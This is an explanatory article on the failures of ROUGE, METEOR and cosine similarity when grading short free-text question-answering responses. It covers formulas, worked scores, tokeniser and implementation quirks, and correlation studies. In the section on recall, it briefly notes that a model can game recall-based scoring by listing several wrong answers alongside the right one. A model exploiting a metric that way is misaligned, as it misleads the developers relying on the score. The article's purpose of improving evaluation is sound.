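# Why ROUGE, METEOR and cosine similarity can mislead when grading free-text answers, especially very short ones

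## Scoring a written answer against a reference answer

Developers of question-answering systems want to know how often a system answers correctly, but a test set can hold tens of thousands of questions, and reading every answer is slow and expensive. Most developers therefore rely on reference-based evaluation, in which a person writes a good answer to each question in advance and a program computes how closely the system's answer resembles it. ROUGE and METEOR compute this from the words the two texts share. Cosine similarity computes it from embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. All three measure resemblance, which can be a very poor guide to correctness when an answer is only a few words long.

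The terms here follow *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022). The reference answer is the text a person wrote, and the candidate answer is the text being scored. Other papers use "gold answer" and "prediction" instead.

### Three answers to one question

*An Empirical Analysis of Multiple-Turn Reasoning Strategies in Reading Comprehension Tasks* (2017) gives an example from MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing search queries. The question is what the capital of Italy is, and the reference answer is "Rome". Suppose three systems reply "Rome", "The capital of Italy is Rome." and "Milan".

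A human grader marks the first two right and the third wrong. The grader judges answer equivalence, which is whether two answers are equally correct for this question, however they are worded. ROUGE, METEOR and the usual form of cosine similarity compare only the candidate and the reference, without using the question or any source passage. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. In a plot summary, two men, who are drug dealers, arrive to pick up a package. The question is who comes for the package, the references are "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and the model answered "two men". The human judgement was 5 out of 5, but ROUGE-L (a common variant of ROUGE) and METEOR both came out at 0.

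The crudest metric is exact match, which is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose answers are all stretches of Wikipedia text, uses both exact match and F1, a less strict score that counts tokens. A token is the unit a program counts, in this case a word. The SQuAD evaluation ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", which leaves five tokens in the second candidate: capital, of, Italy, is, Rome.

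Precision (P) is the share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Italy is Rome. | 1/5 | 1/1 | 0.33 | 0 |
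| Milan | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0 | 0 |

So F1 puts the answers in a defensible order, but the correct sentence loses two thirds of the mark for four extra words, even though they are accurate. When a question has several references, the usual practice is to score the candidate against each and keep the highest score, which helps only if one of the references is a full sentence.

F1 can also give a wrong answer a high score. Chen and colleagues studied ROPES, a dataset whose questions typically offer two possible answers. In one example, the reference was "tip B" and the model answered "tip A". The human rating was 1 out of 5, but F1 was 0.66, well above the score for the correct sentence about Rome. Plain counting would give 0.5, since each text has two tokens and they share one. The higher score probably comes from the cleaning step, which removes the "A" as if it were an article and leaves "tip",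 with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

Some metrics count longer units called n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The cleaned sentence about Rome contains four 2-grams: "capital of", "of Italy", "Italy is" and "is Rome". The one-word reference contains none, so a score that counts only 2-grams has nothing to match, even when the candidate is "Rome" itself.

### Cosine similarity

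Embedding metrics drop the requirement that the words be the same. They rest on an assumption that Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, spell out: the closer two embeddings lie, the more alike the texts are in meaning. Some networks produce an embedding for each word and others produce one for a whole sentence. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

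cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the embeddings' directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, "Rome" is (3, 4), the full sentence is (4, 3) and "Milan" is (5, 12), with lengths 5, 5 and 13. The cosine of "Rome" and the sentence is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The cosine of "Rome" and "Milan" is (15 + 48) / 65 = 0.97, so the wrong city scores slightly higher than the correct sentence. The example proves nothing about any actual network, but it shows that the formula doesn't measure whether an answer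 is true. Whether a correct answer gets a high cosine depends entirely on where the network places the texts.

### What ROUGE and METEOR were for

ROUGE and METEOR were both first developed for tasks other than question answering. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 for grading summaries. According to Oliva and colleagues, its first tests used summarisation data from 2001 to 2003 and compared whole systems.

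METEOR dates from the same year and comes from machine translation. Banerjee and Lavie introduced it in *METEOR* (2005) to repair BLEU, the dominant translation metric of the time, which counts n-gram precision and doesn't directly measure recall. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, then lowers the score if the matched words are scattered. They tested it on English translations of 920 Chinese and 664 Arabic sentences, with four reference translations for each. The texts were a sentence or longer, and developers mostly wanted an average score over the whole set.

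In the TREC question-answering competitions around 1999 and 2000, assessors judged short factual answers by hand as right or wrong, according to *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018). SQuAD could use exact match and F1 because every correct answer was a piece of the passage. Those scores no longer seemed adequate for later datasets, in which people wrote answers in their own words. *S-Net* (2017) gives this as the reason the official MS MARCO tool uses BLEU and ROUGE-L. The Chinese dataset DuReader used the same two metrics, and both datasets used ROUGE-L as the main criterion for ranking systems. According to *A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), the field had no agreed metric for free-form answers and commonly borrowed those of translation and summarisation.

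Researchers then applied the borrowed metrics to much shorter texts. *MS MARCO* (2016) proposes ROUGE-L for long textual answers and separate accuracy measures for numeric ones. This division is sensible, but the dataset also contains one-word answers like "Rome". In NarrativeQA, a set of 46,765 questions about books and films, the average answer has 4.73 tokens. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues still graded such answers with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017).

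NarrativeQA also collected a second human answer to each question and scored it against the first. People scored 57 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and 24 on METEOR. A program that used the reference answer to find and copy the most similar stretch of the plot summary scored 60 and 32. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, since their answers had one reference to match and the program's had two. Still, 57 is surprisingly low for people who had read the summary and were answering simple questions about it. The effect is milder on SQuAD, where human answers score 86.8 on F1 and 77.0 on exact match. Most mismatches there come from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

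### Why they stay in use

Researchers use automatic metrics mainly because human evaluation is expensive. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, call human evaluation the gold standard for nearly all text generation, but note that its expense often leads researchers to use automatic metrics to measure day-to-day progress. A word-counting program costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same score for the same pair of texts, and researchers can compare its scores with those in earlier papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook from June 2026, still lists ROUGE, METEOR and token F1 among its generation metrics, and *BOS Summary*, from November 2026, reports F1 and exact match on a question-answering dataset.

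ROUGE scores from different papers may not measure the same thing, though. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) reviewed benchmark results from 3,867 papers. A large fraction of the ROUGE entries did not specify the ROUGE variant.

### Two ways of testing a metric

Researchers test a metric by comparing it with human graders. One method is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and asks whether the metric's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Three coefficients are common:

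- Pearson's r measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relation.
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it asks only whether the order agrees.
- Kendall's τ looks at every pair of answers. In its simplest form it is the number of pairs that both sides put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation can matter. Nema and Khapra (2018), in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*, compared two people's ratings of the same questions and found that the Spearman correlation was slightly lower than the Pearson. They attributed this to the raters agreeing most about very good and very bad questions.

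The other method compares the metric's right-or-wrong labels with the graders'. Some of these labels will match by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of answers on which the labels match and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often the metric and the graders use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

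Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Chen and colleagues removed the ROPES answers that matched the reference exactly and took 500 of the rest. Human graders gave around 400 of these the lowest grade. If that grade counts as wrong and every higher grade as right, a metric that marks every answer wrong agrees with the graders about 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

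Correlation and kappa can give quite different impressions of the same scores. If graders give the three answers about Italy 5, 5 and 1, while F1 gives them 1, 0.33 and 0, Pearson's r is 0.76. Spearman's ρ is 0.87, the highest possible for a metric that gives the two correct answers different scores. Both correct answers score above the wrong one, but if only F1 scores above 0.5 count as right, the full sentence fails. Observed agreement is then 2/3, chance agreement is 4/9, and kappa is only 0.4. Three answers are too few for a real test, but the same thing can happen with thousands.

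### Ranking systems and grading answers

A metric's correlation with human scores also depends on whether it is calculated across systems or across single answers. A system-level correlation compares each system's average metric score with its average human score, while an answer-level correlation compares the metric score and human score of each answer. Banerjee and Lavie calculated both for METEOR on the Chinese data, using sentences instead of answers. The Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.964 across the seven translation systems and 0.331 across single sentences.

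Averaging explains most of the gap. Each score can be treated as the quality of the sentence plus an error. If the errors are independent, averaging over 920 sentences shrinks them about thirtyfold (the square root of 920), while the differences between good and bad systems remain. Some of the error comes from the human graders, whose scores for single sentences are noisy. When Banerjee and Lavie used human scores that another group had normalised to reduce this noise, the sentence-level figure rose only to 0.365.

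Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in question answering, with much more consistent graders. Two annotators rated 2,500 answers from five systems to DuReader questions, and their ratings correlated at 0.891. ROUGE-L correlated with the human ratings at 0.760 when each data point pooled a system's answers to 30 questions, but at only 0.504 on single answers. It therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the ratings of individual answers (0.504² ≈ 0.25). ROUGE-L may be good enough to show that one system is much better than another, but it is a poor basis for telling a user or a student that a particular answer is wrong.

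Even system-level figures can mislead, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. If one system always replies in full sentences and the references are single words, all its correct answers lose marks in the same way, and a larger test set does not help. Oliva and colleagues also cite work on translation in which the correlations weakened for the best systems and for systems of similar quality, which are usually the ones developers most want to compare.

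Answer-level results also vary considerably between datasets. *MOCHA* (2020), a collection of human scores for answers from several reading-comprehension datasets, reports a Pearson correlation between ROUGE-L and human scores of 0.701 on CosmosQA and 0.297 on MCScript. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates ROUGE's correlation with human judgment as "medium", which is fair as an average but of little help to someone grading a particular set of answers.

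## ROUGE: shared words and the effect of length

ROUGE is a family of scores, and papers on question answering mostly use three of them. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the candidate and the reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts the 2-grams they share. ROUGE-L counts the words that both texts have in the same order, even if other words come in between.

### The formulas

Let the reference have m words and the candidate n words. For ROUGE-N, a program lists every run of N words in each text. For each run it takes the smaller of the two counts, then adds these up:

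matches = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference)

A text of n words contains n − N + 1 runs of N words, so:

- precision = matches / (n − N + 1)
- recall = matches / (m − N + 1)

F1 is their harmonic mean, as in the SQuAD evaluation.

Taking the smaller count means that repetition earns nothing. Against "Rome", the answer "Rome Rome Rome" has one match and a precision of 1/3.

Lin's 2004 paper defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. This made sense for summaries, because the competitions that supplied the test data limited the length of entries, so nobody could raise recall by writing more. Question answering usually has no such limit, and papers on it typically report F1.

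ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The words don't have to be adjacent. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give the definitions for question answering: precision is LCS / n, recall is LCS / m, and F1 is again the harmonic mean. Lin's version allows unequal weights for precision and recall, but equal weights are usual. Substituting the two fractions into the F1 formula gives something much simpler:

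ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

This is twice the number of words in the subsequence, divided by the total number of words in both texts. ROUGE-1 F1 is the same fraction, with the number of matching words in place of LCS. Most of ROUGE's problems with short answers follow from this fraction.

### Word order

Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the man". One candidate reverses the roles, and the other puts the same fact in the passive.

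| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | no | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| the man was bitten by the dog | yes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The false sentence has exactly the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. The true sentence shares four words with the reference ("the" twice, "dog" and "man"). Counted in both sentences, these make up eight of the twelve words, so its score is 8/12.

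ROUGE-L takes word order into account, and it lowers the false sentence to 0.60 because only "the", "bit" and "the" remain in order. But the passive also moves the man to the front, so the longest subsequence it shares with the reference has two words, such as "the dog", and it scores 4/12. ROUGE-L works better when both candidates have the same sentence structure. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and ROUGE-L ranks "police kill the gunman" above "the gunman kill police", while ROUGE-2 scores them equally.

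Many programs offer stemming, which strips word endings so that "dealers" matches "dealer". It doesn't help here, because the usual Porter stemmer only removes regular endings and leaves "bitten" unchanged. Even if "bitten" matched "bit", the true sentence would score only 10/12 on ROUGE-1, still below the false one.

### The length ceiling

The longest common subsequence can't be longer than the reference. If the candidate is at least as long as the reference, the highest possible ROUGE-L F1 is therefore:

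2m / (m + n)

A candidate reaches this ceiling when it contains the whole reference in order. Any further words, even accurate ones, lower the score. For a threshold t, the candidate can pass only if n is at most m(2 − t)/t. With the common threshold of 0.3, the candidate can be at most about 5.67 times as long as the reference.

| Words in the reference | Highest F1 for a 12-word candidate | Longest candidate that can reach 0.3 |
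|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 5 words |
| 2 | 0.29 | 11 words |
| 5 | 0.59 | 28 words |
| 10 | 0.91 | 56 words |

At a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer of six words or more fails against a one-word reference. "The capital of Italy is Rome." has six words, and its ROUGE-L F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. The SQuAD version of F1 gave the same sentence 0.33, which passes, because it ignores "the".

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which examines ROUGE as a test of factual correctness, has a longer example. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". This is, if anything, more careful than the reference, since 1813 is the year of publication. The answer has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so its F1 is 2/13, about 0.15.

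A slightly longer reference helps only a little. Against "in 1813", the same sentence scores 4/14, or 0.29, and still fails. The wrong answer "in 1812" shares one of two words with that reference and scores 0.50. In a real case from the paper, a model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". This also scores 0.50, so the wrong number passes comfortably.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that ROUGE's most frequent error is giving low scores to correct but wordy answers. It also reports that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, accurate or not. The formula makes this nearly inevitable for datasets with short references, because a 101-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words.

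Santilli and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they separated correctness from length. Four people graded each of 450 model answers, and the researchers plotted ROUGE-L F1 against length for the answers on which all four agreed. They found that the score depended heavily on length and favoured short answers, which made it hard to choose any threshold.

The effect on a system's apparent accuracy can be very large. *The Illusion of Progress* tested two small language models on questions from three datasets, with instructions to answer as briefly as possible. It graded the answers both by ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade answers. On NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 questions people had typed into Google, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the judge. LLM judges make mistakes too, but this one would have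 to misgrade roughly three in ten answers to account for the gap.

The researchers also added five sample questions to the prompt, with answers like "Paris" and "Cheetah". Mistral's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 20.9% by ROUGE-L but fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%, by the judge. The sample questions presumably didn't improve the model's knowledge, but they made its answers look more like the references. ROUGE-L gave a lower accuracy than the judge in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD with sample questions, where ROUGE-L gave 22.0% and the judge 18.3%. If the judge was right, ROUGE-L accepted more wrong answers there than it rejected correct ones.

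The ceiling matters more than it used to, partly because the systems being graded have changed. Santilli and colleagues note that researchers first used word-overlap scores on systems they had trained on the same dataset, so those systems had learned to write answers like the references. A general-purpose language model has had no such training and often replies in a sentence, even when the prompt asks it to be brief.

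### Longer answers

The same effect appears with paragraph-length answers. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 answers from seven language models on three datasets. They sorted the answers by length into five bins of equal size and compared their scores. ROUGE-L fell as the answers got longer, and so did BERTScore, an embedding metric. The paper shows the sizes of these declines only in a chart.

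Xian and colleagues suggest that longer answers may contain redundant or less relevant material. That may partly explain the lower scores, since the bins don't hold quality constant. But the formula would lower scores even if quality stayed the same. Adding words to an answer raises ROUGE-L F1 only if the share of new words that extend the common subsequence is more than half the current F1. For an answer scoring 0.3, more than 15% of the new words have to match the reference in the right order. If the reference is a single word that the answer already contains, no new word can match, so any addition lowers the score.

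On ANTIQUE, a dataset of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, Xian and colleagues report that scores from LLM judges rose with answer length, and that the trend was weaker in the human grades. They don't report a fall in the human grades to match the fall in ROUGE-L, which suggests that length isn't simply a sign of a bad answer.

ROUGE-L's performance varied across their datasets. On WikiEval, which has factual questions with fairly definite answers, ROUGE-L's Spearman correlation with human ratings was between 0.44 and 0.75, depending on which model wrote the answers. On ANTIQUE it was between −0.14 and 0.29. So ROUGE-L can be reasonably informative about a long answer when the question has essentially one good answer, but it can be close to useless when many different answers would be good.

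On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, Xian and colleagues also tried a form of exact match that checks only for the short answers. For six of the seven models, it correlated better with the human ratings than ROUGE-L, which compares the whole text. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.49 with exact match and about 0 with ROUGE-L.

### Few possible scores

With a one-word reference, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are always equal. The score is 0 if the candidate doesn't contain the word and 2/(n + 1) if it does, where n is the candidate's length in words. Candidates of one to six words that contain it therefore score 1, 0.67, 0.50, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.29. Non-zero scores depend only on the candidate's length, so "Not 1813" scores 0.67 against "1813", more than four times the score of the correct sentence about Jane Austen.

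Two-word answers aren't much better. If both texts have two words, the only possible scores are 0, 0.50 and 1. When the reference is "in 1813", the vague but acceptable "around 1813" and the wrong "in 1812" both get 0.50, because ROUGE gives "in" the same weight as the year. No threshold can separate them. Losing one word barely changes a long summary's score, but one word is half of a two-word answer.

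A one-word answer contains no 2-grams, so calculating ROUGE-2 precision or recall would mean dividing by zero. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge*, from an open-source evaluation library, handles this by returning 0 whenever either text has no n-grams of the required length. If 40% of a dataset's references are single words, even a system that reproduces every reference exactly will average only 0.60.

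A two-word reference has one 2-gram. If a candidate of n words contains it, ROUGE-2 F1 is 2/n, so the twelve-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* scores 0.17 against "in 1813". The wrong answer "in 1812" correctly scores 0, but so does the right answer "1813", because a single word contains no 2-grams.

### Minus signs, decimals and other scripts

A ROUGE program splits texts into tokens before comparing them, and for short answers this step can matter more than the choice of ROUGE variant. Google's widely used *Python ROUGE Implementation* reproduces the results of Lin's original Perl script. Hugging Face's evaluation library, which many researchers use, relies on Google's code and its default tokeniser, according to a reply in the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?* TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* documents another common library, which aims to imitate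 Google's program and by default replaces all non-alphanumeric characters with spaces.

The code from OpenMMLab, which its developers adapted from TorchMetrics, shows the rule for English text exactly. It converts the text to lower case and replaces everything except the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9 with a space. On short answers, this rule has some odd results:

| Reference | Candidate | Tokens the program compares | ROUGE-1 F1 |
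|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 5 / 5 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | 5.3 | 3, 5 / 5, 3 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | 3.6 | 3, 5 / 3, 6 | 0.50 |
| α-blocker | β-blocker | blocker / blocker | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1000 | 1, 000 / 1000 | 0 |
| Zürich | Zurich | z, rich / zurich | 0 |
| Москва | Москва | none / none | 0 |

The first four rows are wrong answers that get full or half marks (alpha blockers and beta blockers are different classes of drug). The last three are correct answers that score zero, including the Russian for "Moscow" compared with itself. Losing a minus sign would hardly change the score of a long text and wouldn't matter much in most summaries, but when the answer is a temperature or a change in profit, the sign may be what the question is about.

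In the Hugging Face forum thread *ROUGE score problem*, a user compared two Arabic greetings that were identical except for one extra word, and got 0 on every ROUGE variant. If the program had split the text at spaces, all four words of the shorter greeting would have matched words in the five-word one, and ROUGE-L F1 would have been 0.89. One reply traced the zeros to the rule that keeps only the characters a to z and 0 to 9, and suggested a change to the code. Another user tried the fix on Persian and still got zeros, but got sensible scores from a different ROUGE package.

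Google's package now accepts a custom tokeniser, which solves the problem for users who know about the option. Unless the user specifies a tokeniser, OpenMMLab's code chooses between an English and a Chinese one based only on the first candidate answer it receives. If that answer is in English, the code applies the English tokeniser to all the others, and any answer entirely in Chinese characters scores 0.

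Even with a good tokeniser, ROUGE compares whole words, which *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) identifies as a limitation for languages other than English. In Finnish, for example, "in London" is the single word "Lontoossa", which doesn't match "Lontoo", the word for London. A correct one-word answer can score 0 because it has a case ending that the reference lacks.

Optional settings can also change the score. Porter stemming reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers", so each scores 1.00 against the other. The original Perl script could also remove common words before counting. Its list of about 600 words included numbers and the names of days and months, so an answer like "Tuesday" could be removed entirely. Google left this option out of its package, partly because the list included such words.

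ROUGE-L scores can also depend on the implementation. OpenMMLab's code finds the longest unbroken stretch of words that the texts share, then looks for further matches on either side of it, instead of searching for the true longest common subsequence. Take the reference "a b c d e" and the candidate "c x d y e a b", with each letter standing for a word. The longest common subsequence is "c d e", but the code starts from "a b" and finds nothing else, so F1 is 0.33 instead of 0.50. This won't affect many short answers, but it is still a reason for papers to name the software they used as well as the ROUGE variant.

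### Recall and extra references

Using recall instead of F1 removes the penalty for long answers, because the formula for ROUGE-L recall, LCS / m, doesn't include the candidate's length. The sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* then scores 1 against "1813", as it should. Santilli and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its recall was 1, that is, if it contained every word of the reference in order. This rule agreed with their human graders better than ROUGE-L F1 did, but less well than the LLM judges did.

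Recall does not account for extra words in the answer. "1811, 1812, 1813 or 1814" has a recall of 1 against "1813", and so does "Not 1813". As Santilli and colleagues point out, a model can exploit this by producing several wrong answers alongside the right one. Using F1 does not reliably prevent this. The list of four years has five words and an F1 of 0.33, so it passes at a threshold of 0.3, while the correct sentence fails with 0.15.

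Recall also depends on the length of the reference. If the reference is the full sentence and the candidate is "1813", recall is only 1/12. Precision would be 1 here, but it falls to 1/12 when the two texts are swapped. Recall doesn't solve the problem of word order either. "The man bit the dog" still scores higher than the correct passive sentence, by 1.00 to 0.80 on ROUGE-1 and by 0.60 to 0.40 on ROUGE-L. Recall is therefore sensible when the references are only a few words long and the systems have no reason to list alternatives, but it is risky if developers use it to train or select a system.

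Averages can hide these mismatches. A user in the thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?* asked how F1 could be lower than both precision and recall. This can happen when scores are averaged over several answers, though not for a single answer and a single reference. Suppose a system answers "Rome" when the reference is the six-word sentence, and gives the six-word sentence when the reference is "Rome". Average precision and average recall are both 0.58, but each answer has an F1 of 0.29, so the average F1 is also 0.29. Both answers fail at a threshold of 0.3, although they are correct.

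Extra references help only if they cover the wording that the system happens to use. In another example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the question asks for one element that a topographic map shows. The reference is "relief" and the model's answer is "elevation", which scores 0 because the two share no words. Adding "elevation" to the references would correct that score, but "height above sea level" would still score 0. Some programs, including OpenMMLab's, can average the scores across references instead of taking the best one. In that case, an answer that matches one reference perfectly loses marks for each other reference it doesn't match.

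Full-sentence references raise the maximum score a long answer can get, but they also raise the scores of wrong answers. If "The novel was published in 1813" is added as a reference alongside "1813", the correct sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* rises from 0.15 to 0.44 and passes. The wrong answer "The novel was published in 1812" rises from 0 to 0.83.

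## METEOR: word alignment and the penalty on one-word answers

METEOR can match words that ROUGE treats as different, such as synonyms, and it penalizes extra words less. Both features should help with short answers. But METEOR also penalizes scattered matches, and this penalty is at its maximum when only one word matches. In the original version, a one-word answer identical to the reference scores only 0.50.

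### The 2005 algorithm

Banerjee and Lavie's program first pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference. It works in three stages, each of which considers only the words that are still unpaired:

1. Exact matching pairs identical words.
2. Stem matching pairs words with the same Porter stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
3. Synonym matching pairs words that share a synset (a group of synonyms) in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary.

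Each word can have only one partner, and the full set of pairs is called the alignment. Several alignments may be possible, for instance when "the" occurs twice. At each stage the program selects the alignment with the most pairs and breaks ties by selecting the one with the fewest crossings. A crossing occurs where two lines intersect when the texts are written one above the other and a line joins each pair of words.

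For precision (P) and recall (R), a word counts as matched if it has a partner. METEOR combines the two in a harmonic mean that puts nine tenths of the weight on recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

The program then groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The final score is:

score = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

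In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience" and the candidate leaves out "then". All six of the candidate's words match, in two chunks: "the president" and "spoke to the audience". Fmean is 0.87, the penalty is only 0.02, and the score is 0.85.

### One matching word

If the two texts are identical and n words long, there are n matches in one chunk, so the score is 1 − 0.5/n³. This is 0.50 for one word, 0.94 for two and 0.98 for three. A one-word answer that matches exactly therefore loses half its score to a penalty meant to measure word order, even though a single word has no order.

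As a result, scores for different questions aren't comparable. "Rome" scores 0.50 against "Rome", while "The novel was published in 1812" scores 0.83 against the same sentence with the correct year, 1813. If 40% of a dataset's references are single words, a system that reproduces every reference exactly can't average more than 0.80.

The penalty also affects longer answers when only one word matches. If the reference answer is "in 1813", the correct answer "1813" scores 0.26 and the wrong answer "in 1812" scores 0.25.

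The penalty helped very little even in translation. On the Arabic data, Banerjee and Lavie found a sentence-level correlation with human scores of 0.340 using Fmean alone and 0.347 with the penalty. On the Chinese data, the correlation was 0.327 without the penalty and 0.331 with it. There is a good case for dropping the penalty when grading very short answers.

### Exemptions and later versions

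In December 2006, the developers exempted identical texts from the penalty. The Perl script by Banerjee, Lavie and Agarwal sets the penalty to zero if every word in both texts is matched and all the matches form one chunk. The answer "Rome" then scores 1 against the reference "Rome". The answer "in Rome" is still penalized because "in" has no match, and it scores 0.45 with the original parameters.

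The exemption also disappears from the script's overall score for a system. The script adds up the matches, chunks and lengths over the whole test set and applies the formula to the totals, rather than averaging the scores of single answers. If a system gets 1,000 one-word answers exactly right, every answer scores 1. But the totals are 1,000 matches in 1,000 chunks, so the overall score with the script's English parameters is 0.72.

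Many researchers use a different program that has no exemption. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score* implements METEOR for NLTK, a popular Python library, with the 2005 parameters as defaults. A perfect one-word answer therefore scores 0.50. Hugging Face's version calls the NLTK code with the same defaults, so it also gives 0.50. The problem is easy to miss in tests on longer texts. In NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor*, "The cat sat on the mat" scores about 0.998 against itself.

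Later versions also changed the parameters. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, wrote the formula in a general form:

Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

The original values are α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. With one match, chunks / matches is 1, so β has no effect and the penalty is γ. Lavie and Agarwal tuned the parameters to fit human ratings of translations. *The METEOR metric for automatic evaluation of machine translation* (Lavie and Denkowski, 2009) later described values tuned to human rankings. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) gave another English set and a "universal" set for languages without a tuned set of their own.

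The table shows what identical texts would score without an exemption.

| Parameters | β | γ | 1 word | 2 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, original | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2007, English | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2007, French | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 2009, English rankings | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 2014, English | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
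| 2014, universal | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

With the 2007 French values, any answer with only one matching word scores 0 unless the exemption applies, which is absurd for short answers. The 2007 paper also gives German the values that the Perl script gives Spanish, and vice versa, so one of them has the two languages swapped. A longer German answer with a single matching word keeps 25% of its Fmean with the paper's values and 2% with the script's.

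Denkowski and Lavie's 2014 paper doesn't mention an exemption, though the Java program it describes, Meteor 1.5, may have one. Even if it does, the exemption would help only with complete matches. With the English parameters, the penalty is large even for ordinary translations. In a sample run of 2,489 segments in Denkowski's manual for the program, *Meteor 1.5*, it reduced an Fmean of 0.65 to a final score of 0.32. This kind of penalty may partly explain why people scored so much lower on METEOR than on ROUGE-L in NarrativeQA.

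So a METEOR score means little unless the reader knows which program produced it. Some researchers run the Java program through other software, such as the audio-captioning toolkit aac-metrics, which uses the Java defaults unless the user changes them (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.meteor*). Yet *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found that authors named the library for only 34.2% of the metrics used at INLG, a conference on text generation, and 42.6% at ACL, a major language-processing conference.

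### The weight on recall

If the reference has m words, the candidate has n and k of them match, the original Fmean simplifies to:

Fmean = 10k / (n + 9m)

An extra word in the reference therefore adds nine times as much to the denominator as an extra word in the candidate. ROUGE-L F1 treats them equally, because its denominator is m + n. The twelve-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* shows the difference:

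| Candidate | Reference | METEOR | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the twelve-word sentence | 1813 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1813 | the twelve-word sentence | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both candidates are correct, but METEOR scores the long one about five times as high as the short one. The long candidate gets 10/21 and the short one gets 10/109 before the penalty, which halves both scores.

This preference makes sense for translation, where leaving out half a sentence is a serious error. Banerjee and Lavie found that recall alone correlated better with human scores than precision did (0.320 against 0.286 on the Chinese data). The preference makes much less sense in question answering, where "1813" can fully answer the question. With the 2009 ranking parameters, which increase the weight on recall to 0.95, the longer candidate scores about seven times as high as the shorter one.

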